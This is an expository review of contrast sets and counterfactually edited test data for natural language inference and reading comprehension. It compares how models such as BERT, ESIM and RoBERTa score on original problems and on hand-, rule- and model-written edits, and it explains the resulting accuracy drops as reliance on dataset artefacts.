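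BoolQ pairs questions that people typed into Google with passages from Wikipedia. One edit changed "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" to "Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series?", which changed the answer from no to yes. The 339 edited questions come from only 70 original questions. If the model tends to get all the edits of an original question right or all of them wrong, the standard error of its accuracy on the edited questions could be as high as 5.4 points, compared with 2.5 if the questions were independent. The drop in accuracy on the edited questions is probably real, but it could be ten points larger or smaller than measured.

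Gardner and colleagues conclude that the models have "overfit" to artefacts in the datasets. The evidence is strongest for grammar parsing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but if it is changed to "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser was right on 64.7 percent of the original sentences and 46.0 percent of the edited ones, but it got both versions right in only 17.3 percent of cases. It therefore got exactly one version right in about 76 percent of cases. Since there are normally only two plausible answers, it must usually have given the same answer to both versions.

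In a sample of 100 DROP variants, the model did best on edits that added reasoning steps to the question, with an F1 of 67.5, so the added steps probably don't explain the drop. The model scored 53.2 on edits that reversed part of the question's meaning, such as replacing "shortest" with "longest", and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. The original questions about events usually follow the order of the passage, so the low score on reordered events is consistent with the model relying on that order.

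### Are the edited problems harder for people?

Accuracy might also have dropped because the edited problems are harder or have more wrong labels. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, using at least 100 original problems and one variant of each. Nobody was tested on a dataset they had written edits for.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's drop | Model's drop |
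|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

The IMDb results are good evidence against the objection, because people did almost equally well on both versions and the model did not. On Quoref, people's scores dropped nearly half as much as the model's, so part of the model's drop may come from harder problems or doubtful labels. The PERSPECTRUM result is inconclusive. With about 100 problems, each human score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between a drop of 1.2 points and one of 4.6 could easily be due to chance.

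The test also left out DROP and MC-TACO, which had the two largest drops, and BoolQ, one of the two datasets closest to NLI. The people tested were specialists who knew how contrast sets work, so any of them who saw both versions of a problem could have guessed that the second answer would differ from the first.

A contrast set can reveal a model's failure but cannot confirm its success, even if the variants are no harder than the seeds. Gardner and colleagues note that the same is true of ordinary test sets. They describe a model's result as an upper bound on how well its decision boundary matches the true one near the seeds, since adding variants can turn a fully correct set into a failed one but never the reverse.

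### Crowd-edited SNLI problems

Kaushik and colleagues chose 2,500 SNLI pairs with equal numbers of each label: 1,750 from the training set, 250 from the validation set and 500 from the test set. In one task, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis, once for each of the two other labels. In another, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise in the same way. Each original pair therefore has four variants. The instructions were to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

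The researchers identified seven common types of edit to the hypothesis:

| Edit | What the premise describes | Original hypothesis | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove an action | A woman washing dishes at a river | A woman washes dishes in the river while camping. | A woman washes dishes in the river. | Neutral → entailment |
| Replace a person, thing or place | Students in a lecture hall | Students are indoors. | Students are on the soccer field. | Entailment → contradiction |
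| Add a detail | An older man with glasses | The man has no glasses. | The man wears bifocals. | Contradiction → neutral |
| Add a relationship | One woman speaking to another | A woman is talking to another woman. | A woman is talking to a family member. | Entailment → neutral |
| Change a number | Farmers, and a lady with a baby and four other children | The lady has three children. | The lady has many children. | Contradiction → entailment |
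| Add or remove a negation | An older man with glasses | The man has no glasses. | The man wears glasses. | Contradiction → entailment |
| Write something unrelated to the premise | A female athlete running on a street | A woman is sitting on a white couch. | A woman owns a white couch. | Contradiction → neutral |

They also found seven common types of edit to the premise:

| Edit | Hypothesis | Change to the premise | Label |
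|---|---|---|---|
| Add direct evidence | The man was walking to meet a friend. | The man is now walking away from his friend. | Neutral → contradiction |
| Add indirect evidence | He is fishing. | The man on the river bank now has only a camera with him. | Neutral → contradiction |
| Replace a person, thing or place | A man is outside. | The man is in front of a chair instead of a grill. | Entailment → neutral |
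| Change a number | A tall person on a bike. | The cycling competition is now for people above 7 ft. | Neutral → entailment |
| Remove evidence | A girl with a tennis ball in her pocket. | The girl still has a ball, but the premise doesn't mention a pocket. | Entailment → neutral |
| Use a more general word | There is an elderly woman in a crowd. | "Woman" becomes "person". | Entailment → neutral |
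| Replace evidence | A woman uses a tool. | The woman reads about scissors instead of cutting with them. | Entailment → contradiction |

Some of these labels are debatable. The children in the field may not all be the lady's own, and a man with only a camera could still be fishing unless "only" rules out a fishing rod. Edits like these may require more guesswork than a typical SNLI problem.

Three other workers checked whether each new pair fitted its label. If all three agreed, the researchers followed their verdict. Otherwise, the researchers decided. They kept a seed only if all four of its variants passed, and discarded about 9 percent of the data. This left 3,332 training, 400 validation and 800 test pairs with revised premises, and the same numbers with revised hypotheses. *PairCFR* (2024), which trains on the same data, reports 1,666 training, 200 validation and 400 test seeds remaining.

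The workers who checked the pairs judged an existing label, whereas the workers who relabelled SNLI chose a label without knowing the original one. Accepting a plausible label is probably easier than arriving at it independently. Kaushik and colleagues did not report how accurately people label the edited pairs.

In a study by Srikanth and Rudinger, one researcher edited 300 SNLI premises and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the three labels were equally common, this would correspond to agreement on about 85 percent of pairs. As a rough guide, even careful researchers may therefore disagree about one edited premise in seven.

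Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit IMDb reviews, and Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the same reviews. BERT's accuracy fell by 4.1 to 5.2 points on the workers' edits, depending on the training data, and by 9.6 points on the experts' edits. People did almost equally well on the expert-edited reviews and the originals, so this comparison supports the advice to use experts. It also means that the size of a drop can depend on who writes the edits.

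### Accuracy by training data

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on seven combinations of original and edited SNLI pairs. The table gives its accuracy in percent on each kind of test problem.

| Training data | Originals | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | All revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals (1,670 pairs) | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| Revised premises (3,300) | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
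| Revised hypotheses (3,300) | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 57.2 |
| All revised (6,600) | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 66.2 |
| Originals and all revised (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| Originals (8,300) | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| Originals (500,000) | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

When training used 1,670 original pairs, accuracy fell by 32.5 points on revised premises and by 12.7 points on revised hypotheses. The standard error of the larger drop is below 5 points even under the most pessimistic assumptions, so chance cannot explain that drop.

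*Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference Models* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) gives an example of a classifier failing to change its prediction when an edit changes the correct label. The premise "A man in a boom lift bucket welds" entails "A man is working". Changing "man" in the premise to "woman" makes the pair a contradiction, and changing it to "person" makes it neutral. A classifier trained on the originals predicted "entailment" for all three pairs.

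### Why training on revised premises fails on the originals

Kaushik and colleagues report that the failure also occurs in the other direction. BERT trained on revised premises got 66.3 percent of the revised-premise problems right but only 50.6 percent of the originals. But the model trained on revised hypotheses scored 71.9 percent on the originals, which was higher than its score on revised-hypothesis problems and nearly as high as that of the model trained on 1,670 originals.

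The difference follows from how the two sets are built. Each hypothesis in the revised-premise set occurs twice, with the two labels that the seed did not have. Suppose that a model ignores the premise and gets a share *a* of the seeds right. Whenever it is right on a seed, it gets both revised premises wrong, because it repeats an answer that is no longer correct. Whenever it is wrong on a seed, its answer is one of the other two labels, so it gets exactly one of the two revised premises right. Its accuracy on revised premises is therefore

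(1 − a) / 2

The hypothesis-only classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues trained come close to this prediction:

| Training data for the hypothesis-only classifier | Originals | Revised premises | Predicted by the formula | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals (500,000 pairs) | 69.0 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 53.2 |
| Originals (8,300) | 60.2 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 46.6 |
| Originals and all revised (8,300) | 44.0 | 25.8 | 28.0 | 43.2 |
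| All revised (6,600) | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 |

The better a cue in the hypothesis works on the original examples, the more it lowers accuracy when the premise is revised. If the BERT model trained on 500,000 originals had relied only on the hypothesis, it would have scored about 5 percent on the examples with revised premises. It scored 54.3 percent, so it must often have used the premise.

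Training on revised premises reverses the cues in the hypotheses. If an SNLI writer wrote "The man is sleeping" as a contradiction, the revised-premise set contains this hypothesis once as an entailment and once as neutral, but never as a contradiction. A model can then learn that "sleeping" makes contradiction less likely, a new shortcut that fails on the original examples.

The workers often added general words like "person" and "something" to the premise to turn an entailment into a neutral pair, so these words may have become cues as well.

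Revised hypotheses resemble the originals more closely, because in both cases somebody wrote a hypothesis to fit a given premise and label. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on all of SNLI still scored 53.2 percent on them, which suggests that they retain many of the old artefacts. This can explain why models trained on revised hypotheses do well on the originals.

Accuracy drops whether a model is trained on original premises and tested on revised ones or the reverse, which makes it hard to treat revised premises as a neutral measure of inference. If the first drop shows that a model has not learned to infer, so does the second. Both models may have failed to learn it, since each can pick up cues that work only in its own training set.

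The 32.5-point drop has two parts. BERT scored 72.2 percent on originals after training on originals, and 66.3 percent on revised premises after training on revised premises. This 5.9-point difference roughly measures how much harder the revised premises are for a model trained on them. The other 26.6 points are the difference between 66.3 percent and the 39.7 percent BERT scored on revised premises after training on originals. Both scores are on revised premises, so this part comes from the training data rather than harder test problems. The split is approximate because the model trained on revised premises had twice as many training pairs, though no more distinct hypotheses.

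A difference in writing style probably does not explain the mismatch. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish original pairs from pairs with revised premises, and its accuracy was 64.8 percent, slightly below the 66.7 percent from always choosing the more common kind.

### Does the drop shrink with more training data?

A training set of 1,670 pairs is very small for NLI, so the 32.5-point drop might come from too little training. Later papers seem to support this. Yang and colleagues trained BERT on the same set and found a similar drop, from 75.5 to 41.8 percent. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trained BERT on parts of SNLI and reported 90 percent on ordinary test pairs and 66.9 percent on revised premises, a drop of 23.1 points. In a second experiment, the drop was 18.9 points.

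The table compares these results. R is the share of its above-chance performance that a model retains on revised premises.

| Model and source | Training data | Labels | Ordinary test pairs | Revised premises | Drop | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019 | 1,670 original pairs | 3 | 72.2 | 39.7 | 32.5 | 16 |
| BERT, Yang and colleagues | The same set | 3 | 75.5 | 41.8 | 33.7 | 20 |
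| RoBERTa, Yang and colleagues | The same set | 3 | 81.4 | 51.5 | 29.9 | 38 |
| BERT, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019 | 8,300 original pairs | 3 | 77.8 | 44.6 | 33.2 | 25 |
| BERT, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 original pairs | 3 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 36.1 | 37 |
| BERT, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020 | Part of SNLI | 2 | 90.0 | 66.9 | 23.1 | 42 |
| BERT, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020 | Another part of SNLI | 2 | 91.6 | 72.7 | 18.9 | 55 |

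The two results from 2020 are not comparable with the others. That project used a version of SNLI in which people had marked the words that justify each label, and the researchers selected pairs by the number of marked words. One experiment required at least ten, and no neutral pair had that many, so only entailment and contradiction remained. The other experiment, with the 23.1-point drop, probably used two labels as well, because accuracy on revised premises levelled off just above 50 percent, near chance for two labels, when random words replaced all the marked words in the training data. In both experiments, the ordinary test pairs also came from the selected part of SNLI and were not the original pairs whose premises people had revised.

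Leaving out neutral pairs can raise the same model's score considerably. In Srikanth and Rudinger's results for RoBERTa on edited premises, the model got 76 percent right when the label changed from entailment to contradiction and 90 percent right in the opposite direction, an average of 83 percent. Its average was 73 percent when the four kinds of edit that involve neutral pairs were included.

The three results from 2019 with original training pairs allow a fairer comparison, because the model, labels and test problems are the same. With 500,000 training pairs instead of 1,670, the model was slightly less robust as measured by the drop, which grew from 32.5 to 36.1 points, but much more robust as measured by R, which rose from 16 to 37.

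Averaging accuracy over a seed and its two versions with revised premises avoids the problem that hypothesis cues help on one set and hurt on the other. The three share a hypothesis but have different labels, so a model that ignores the premise gets exactly one of them right. If the scores on the originals also hold for these seeds, BERT's average accuracy over the three was 50.5 percent with 1,670 training pairs, 55.7 percent with 8,300 and 66.3 percent with 500,000. The model therefore learned to use the premise better with more training data.

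The drop probably did not shrink with more SNLI data because models also learn the artefacts more thoroughly from it. When the training set grew from 8,300 to 500,000 pairs, the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy rose from 60.2 to 69.0 percent on the originals and fell from 20.5 to 15.4 percent on revised premises.

BERT's score of 39.7 percent on revised premises, barely above chance, is weak evidence of what BERT can learn, because it rose to 54.3 percent with more data of the same kind. The choice of model also matters, since RoBERTa reached 51.5 percent with the small training set alone. But too little training cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of problem, because the gap was just as large with 500,000 pairs.

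The content of the training data seems to matter more than its size. Trained on 8,300 pairs that included edited ones, BERT scored 64.6 percent on revised premises, 10 points more than when trained on 500,000 original pairs. But Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that training with edited pairs gave no advantage on MNLI over the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs, so the higher score does not mean that BERT became better at inference in general.

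The drop also varies between sets of edited premises. After training on all of SNLI, RoBERTa lost about 18 points of accuracy on Srikanth and Rudinger's edits, half the 36.1 points that BERT lost on the crowd workers' edits. The smaller drop is surprising because Srikanth and Rudinger chose seeds that simple models could solve from artefacts. RoBERTa is the stronger model, which may explain part of the difference. The edits also differ in size, since Srikanth and Rudinger sometimes rewrote most of a premise, as when they moved the girl and her ox to the Sahara, while the crowd workers had to avoid unnecessary changes. If a single changed word is easier to overlook than a new scene, smaller edits would produce larger drops. Testing the same model on both sets would separate the two explanations.

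## Edits generated by rules, word lists and models

Editing problems by hand is slow, but a program can quickly make thousands of variants if the edit itself determines the new label. For example, if the program replaces "saxophone" with "electric guitar", the new sentence should contradict the old one, whatever else the sentence contains. But rules like this have exceptions, so the drop in accuracy on a generated test depends on both the model and how often the rule gives the right label.

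### One-word replacements

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from the SNLI training set and turned each into several hypotheses by replacing one word or short phrase. A synonym or a more general word should give an entailment. An antonym or another member of the same category should give a contradiction, because in SNLI both sentences are taken to describe the same event.

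The replacement words came from websites for learners of English and from WordNet, a database of relations between words. All the replacements occur in the SNLI training data, so none were new to the models. A filter removed sentences in which the replacement created a rare two-word sequence, as when "Syria" replaces "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan.

Three crowd workers then checked each pair, and the majority decided its label. This left 8,193 pairs: 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. The researchers estimate that people would score 94.1 percent on them, compared with 87.7 percent on the SNLI test set.

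They tested four neural networks from before BERT and a simple rule that looks up the two words in WordNet. The networks included ESIM and KIM, a version of ESIM that also receives WordNet's relations between the words.

| Model | Training data | SNLI test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 84.7 | 51.9 | 32.8 |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI and MNLI | 84.9 | 65.8 | 19.1 |
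| Residual encoder | SNLI | 86.0 | 62.2 | 23.8 |
| Residual encoder | SNLI and MNLI | 84.6 | 68.2 | 16.4 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9 | 65.6 | 22.3 |
| ESIM | SNLI and MNLI | 86.3 | 74.9 | 11.4 |
| KIM | SNLI | 88.6 | 83.5 | 5.1 |
| WordNet rule | None | – | 85.8 | – |

These drops compare scores on two different sets of problems rather than on seeds and their variants, and they depend on the mix of labels. A model that always answers "contradiction" would score 87.4 percent on the new test, more than any model in the table. The networks without WordNet tended to wrongly answer "entailment" when the two sentences shared nearly all their words. ESIM got 99.7 percent of the synonym pairs right but only about 61 percent of the rest. It would have scored about 81 percent if half of the test had been synonym pairs.

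Accuracy also varied greatly between categories of words:

| Category | Example | Pairs | Decomposable attention | Residual encoder | ESIM | KIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 97.5 | 86.1 | 99.7 | 92.1 | 70.5 |
| Colours | red, blue | 699 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Cardinal numbers | five, seven | 759 | 53.5 | 53.1 | 75.5 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
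| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 1,147 | 41.6 | 58.2 | 70.4 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 15.2 | 66.2 | 25.4 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Ordinal numbers | fifth, 16th | 663 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 21.0 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

### Missing word knowledge or missing inference?

The drop seems to come mainly from missing word knowledge. ESIM's accuracy depended on how many training contradictions had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis. It was 40.2 percent for word pairs with no such examples, 70.6 percent for pairs with one to four, 91.4 percent for pairs with five to nine, and 98.5 percent for pairs with 100 or more. Every word occurred in the training data, but many of the pairs did not, so the models often had no chance to learn that the two words exclude each other.

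KIM's result supports the same conclusion. Adding WordNet's relations raised accuracy by only 0.7 points on the SNLI test set but by 17.9 points on the new test. A list of word relations should not have helped so much if ESIM had been unable to draw the inference at all.

Missing facts about particular words do not fully explain some of the failures. Any two different ordinal numbers exclude each other, so a model that had learned this rule would not need to see "fifth" and "16th" together. Having the information was not always enough either. KIM got only 5 percent of the planet pairs right, although a simple rule using the same database got them all right.

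KIM's word knowledge did not give it a general ability to infer, despite its small drop on the replacement test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained KIM on SNLI and tested it on MNLI, which contains other kinds of text. Its accuracy fell from 88.6 to 61.7 percent, nearly as much as ESIM's, which fell from 88.0 to 59.2.

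### Swapped word pairs

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, looked for three possible causes of error:

- **Insensitivity:** the model keeps its old answer after a small edit that changes the label.
- **Polarity:** the model gives whichever label a word pair has most often in the training data.
- **Unseen pairs:** the model fails because no training problem has these two words in this order, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis.

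The researchers chose SNLI training problems with a related word in each sentence and swapped the two words. "A soccer game occurring at sunset" contradicts "A basketball game is occurring at sunrise", and it still does after "sunset" and "sunrise" are swapped. Swapping a general word with a more specific one often changes the label. If a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge, it follows that two siblings are on a bridge, but swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" makes the label neutral, because the bridge may not be a footbridge.

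They tested ESIM, the decomposable attention model and a weaker network called a conditional encoder.

| Problems | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, original | 97.0 | 94.6 | 82.0 |
| Antonyms swapped, label stays the same | 93.3 | 94.6 | 73.2 |
| One antonym replaced, label changes | 55–57 | 63–65 | 48–54 |
| General and specific words, original | 89.8 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
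| General and specific words swapped, all | 64.8 | 69.1 | 54.3 |
| General and specific words swapped, label changes | 31.5 | 50.9 | 27.1 |

Swapping antonyms hardly affected the two stronger models. They may have learned that antonymy works in both directions, or they may have ignored the swap, which also gives the right answer. To separate the two explanations, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues replaced one antonym with a word related to the other. For example, "An elderly woman sitting on a bench" contradicts "A young mother sits down", but is neutral towards "An aged mother sits down". About half of these edits changed the label, and ESIM got only 55 to 57 percent of those problems right. In one of the two sets, 100 of its 131 errors repeated its answer to the original problem.

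Insensitivity also explains most of the drop for swaps of general and specific words. About 42 percent of these swaps changed the label. The figures in the table imply that ESIM's accuracy on the swaps that kept the label was about 89 percent, almost the same as before the swap.

The decomposable attention model got 98 percent of the swapped antonym problems right when the word pair occurred in the training data in its new order, but only 20 out of 40 when it did not. It also scored only 64 percent on the 69 problems where polarity did not match the label, but these include the 40 with unseen pairs. It got 24 of the other 29 right, so most of its errors in this group came from unseen pairs rather than misleading polarity.

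The researchers also tested sentence pairs that differed only in their antonyms, as in the replacement test by Glockner and colleagues. ESIM and the decomposable attention model scored about 95 percent on antonyms in their original order, but only 57.5 and 50 percent on unseen pairs. Both models could therefore handle nearly identical sentences, which supports the view that they had not learned particular word pairs.

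All the original problems came from the training data, so the models had already seen them with their labels. This makes the drops in accuracy larger than they would be with unseen problems. ESIM scored 97 percent on the original antonym problems but 88.2 percent on SNLI's development set.

### Stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) chose the edits in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by examining 100 MNLI problems that one of the best models had got wrong. They attributed 29 of the errors to misleading word overlap, 13 to negation, and a few each to antonyms, numbers, long premises and faulty grammar. They then built a test for each of these six causes.

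| Test | Construction | Label | People's agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | A sentence from MNLI and a copy with an antonym in place of one noun or adjective | Always contradiction | 86% |
| Numerical reasoning | A sentence from an algebra problem and a copy with a new number or an added "more than" or "less than" | All three, set by rules | 91% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Unchanged | 91% |
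| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Unchanged | – |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Unchanged | 85% |
| Spelling errors | One misspelled word in the hypothesis | Unchanged | – |

The antonymy and numerical tests consist of new problems, so they have no seeds for comparison. The other four tests use edited MNLI development problems with their original labels.

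Naik and colleagues tested six models that predate BERT. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo later ran the same tests on the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020). The table gives accuracy in percent, using the matched genres for tests based on MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | Antonymy | Numbers | Overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
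|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| Simple BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
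| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |

The antonymy results resemble those for one-word replacements. The early models usually predicted "entailment" when they were wrong. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model got right, 90 percent occurred in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57 percent of the pairs that both got wrong. The pretrained models did far better, probably because they had learned about many more words from large amounts of ordinary text. Since people confirmed only 86 percent of the labels in a sample, XLNet's 74.7 percent may be close to the highest meaningful score.

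The numerical test is weaker evidence about generalisation. Most MNLI problems don't involve quantities, so a model can do well on MNLI without having learned to compare numbers. The early models scored below chance because they predicted entailment based on word overlap, and every hypothesis in the test shares most of its words with its premise.

### Why adding a tautology is not a minimal edit

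A tautology is a statement that is true in every situation, so adding one to a hypothesis doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. If a premise entails "He ran", it also entails "He ran and true is true". Contradictory and neutral pairs logically keep their labels for the same reason. People mostly agreed with the labels as well.

A minimal edit in a contrast set changes something that affects the answer, such as who did what, and leaves a sentence that somebody might plausibly write. Adding a tautology makes the sentence strange without changing the inference. A test that adds tautologies therefore measures whether a model can ignore irrelevant text of a kind it has probably never seen, much like the distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to reading passages. That ability is useful, but a model without it could still draw the right conclusions from normal sentences.

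The variants are also less diverse than you would expect from their number. The same phrase appears in all of the roughly 10,000 problems in a test, so the score precisely measures how a model reacts to that phrase, but the model may react differently to another. A simple BiLSTM trained with "and false is not true" learned to ignore it, but its accuracy collapsed when the phrase was "green is not red".

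It is hard to tell why the phrases cause errors. Naik and colleagues think the extra words reduce the overlap between premise and hypothesis, which makes models predict "neutral". The early models did wrongly predict "neutral" more often. But when Aspillaga and colleagues added copies of "and true is true" to the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points with one copy, then rose with each further copy almost back to normal. More copies reduce the overlap further, so overlap can't be the whole explanation for XLNet.

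The negation test does not clearly measure the effect of negation. Naik and colleagues found no increase in contradiction predictions, though one would be expected if models treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. The test also covers only "not", as *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) points out, and leaves out other words that models associate with contradiction. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa had similar scores on the test but made different errors. BERT and XLNet mostly mistook entailments for neutral pairs, while RoBERTa mostly mistook neutral pairs for entailments.

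### Changing the grammar of a sentence

Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, generated more natural variants with a detailed grammar of English that linguists had developed over more than twenty years. The method has four steps:

1. A parser uses the grammar to convert a sentence into a formal description of its structure and meaning.
2. A rule changes one part of this description. For "Alice saw Bob", it might change the tense or add the element that produces "It is Alice who saw Bob", a construction called an it-cleft.
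3. The grammar generates every sentence that fits the new description.
4. The language model GPT-2 picks the most natural of these sentences.

The method can also form questions, negations and passives, add "may", swap subject and object, and combine several changes. It worked for only about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MNLI. The parser is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the variants probably come from simpler problems than average.

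The new label depends on the kind of change. Rewriting both sentences in the same way, as passives or as clefts, keeps the label. Adding "may" to the premise makes the pair neutral, because something that may be true isn't necessarily true. Putting one sentence in the past and the other in the future also makes the pair neutral, on the assumption that events at different times rarely affect each other. This assumption can fail, as when "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating".

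Three experts checked 100 random pairs and agreed with 79 percent of the labels. Their agreement was 92 percent for changes meant to keep the label and 76 percent for changes meant to alter it.

The table gives the accuracy of four models on MNLI problems before and after each change.

| Change | New label | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences passive | Same | 89.3 → 85.4 | 93.6 → 87.1 | 94.4 → 88.8 | 95.3 → 91.0 |
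| Both sentences clefts | Same | 88.4 → 83.2 | 89.6 → 84.4 | 90.8 → 85.6 | 91.9 → 85.2 |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | Neutral | 87.0 → 42.0 | 88.6 → 41.2 | 90.1 → 35.5 | 91.6 → 42.0 |
| "May" added to the premise | Neutral | 88.7 → 13.8 | 90.2 → 13.8 | 91.3 → 13.1 | 90.9 → 15.1 |
| Future premise, past hypothesis | Neutral | 89.1 → 7.7 | 94.1 → 8.6 | 91.4 → 8.1 | 93.2 → 5.4 |

The results on SNLI were similar, except that passives and clefts cost the models less than 5 points.

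Zgreabăn and colleagues object that unusual syntax may itself be harder for models, so a drop does not necessarily reflect poor generalisation. Some of the generated sentences are odd, such as "It is sports that was being played by a boy". The passives and clefts give a rough measure of the effect of syntax, because they change the syntax and keep the label. They lowered the models' accuracy on MNLI by 4 to 7 points, and wrong labels might account for much of that, since the experts disagreed with 8 percent of such labels. The objection is therefore a good reason not to read these small drops as a failure to generalise. It does not explain the drops of 45 to 88 points from changes of tense and "may", which alter the syntax much less.

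Wrong labels can't explain these large drops either. If the experts' disagreement means that about a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would still score around 76 percent. A lack of suitable training examples is a better explanation. Only 0.6 percent of the MNLI sentences that the parser could analyse contain "may", and Li and colleagues suggest that the shortage of such sentences and of pairs with different tenses caused the low scores. Clefts are even rarer, at 0.2 percent, but a model can get those right without having learned about clefts, as long as its answer doesn't change after the edit.

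The label rule also makes the large drops hard to interpret. Every variant with "may" or mixed tenses is labeled neutral, so a model could score 100 percent on these variants by always answering "neutral". After additional training on such variants, RoBERTa-large scored 99 percent on them. Experts agreed with the rule much less often than that, so the model probably learned the rule rather than how people understand tense and possibility.

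### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits that no fixed rule covers, but nothing guarantees that the edited problem's label is correct. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) asked seven language models to make SNLI problems more challenging with minimal changes that kept the label. They then tested one classifier, a small version of BERT, on the edited problems from all seven models. It had scored 86.3 percent on the originals.

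| Writer of the edits | Classifier's accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4 | 73.0 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 63.9 | 22.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6 | 37.7 |

The classifier is the same in every row, so the differences come from the edits. Nobody checked the labels, and wrong labels probably explain much of the variation, since edits from older models caused the largest drops. On a news dataset, where a small edit seldom changes the topic, the classifier's accuracy stayed within two points of its score on the originals. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) also found that language models' attempts to change the label succeeded much less often in NLI than in topic classification.

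Carefully checking the labels doesn't make model-written edits equivalent to human-written ones. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) compared the two on the reading comprehension datasets DROP and CondaQA. CondaQA tests negation, and each of its questions comes with an original passage and three edited ones. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and an edit adds the guitar to the losses. GPT-4-Turbo wrote new questions and edits for the same passages, using prompts the researchers had refined over several rounds.

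Sixteen NLP researchers compared samples from both sources and often preferred GPT-4-Turbo's edits because those edits followed the guidelines more closely. For the difficulty test, Gill and colleagues kept only model-written items that one team member had judged valid and that at least two of three people answered the same way. The table shows how often five language models got every version of a question right.

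| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 28 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 34 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 60 | 76 |
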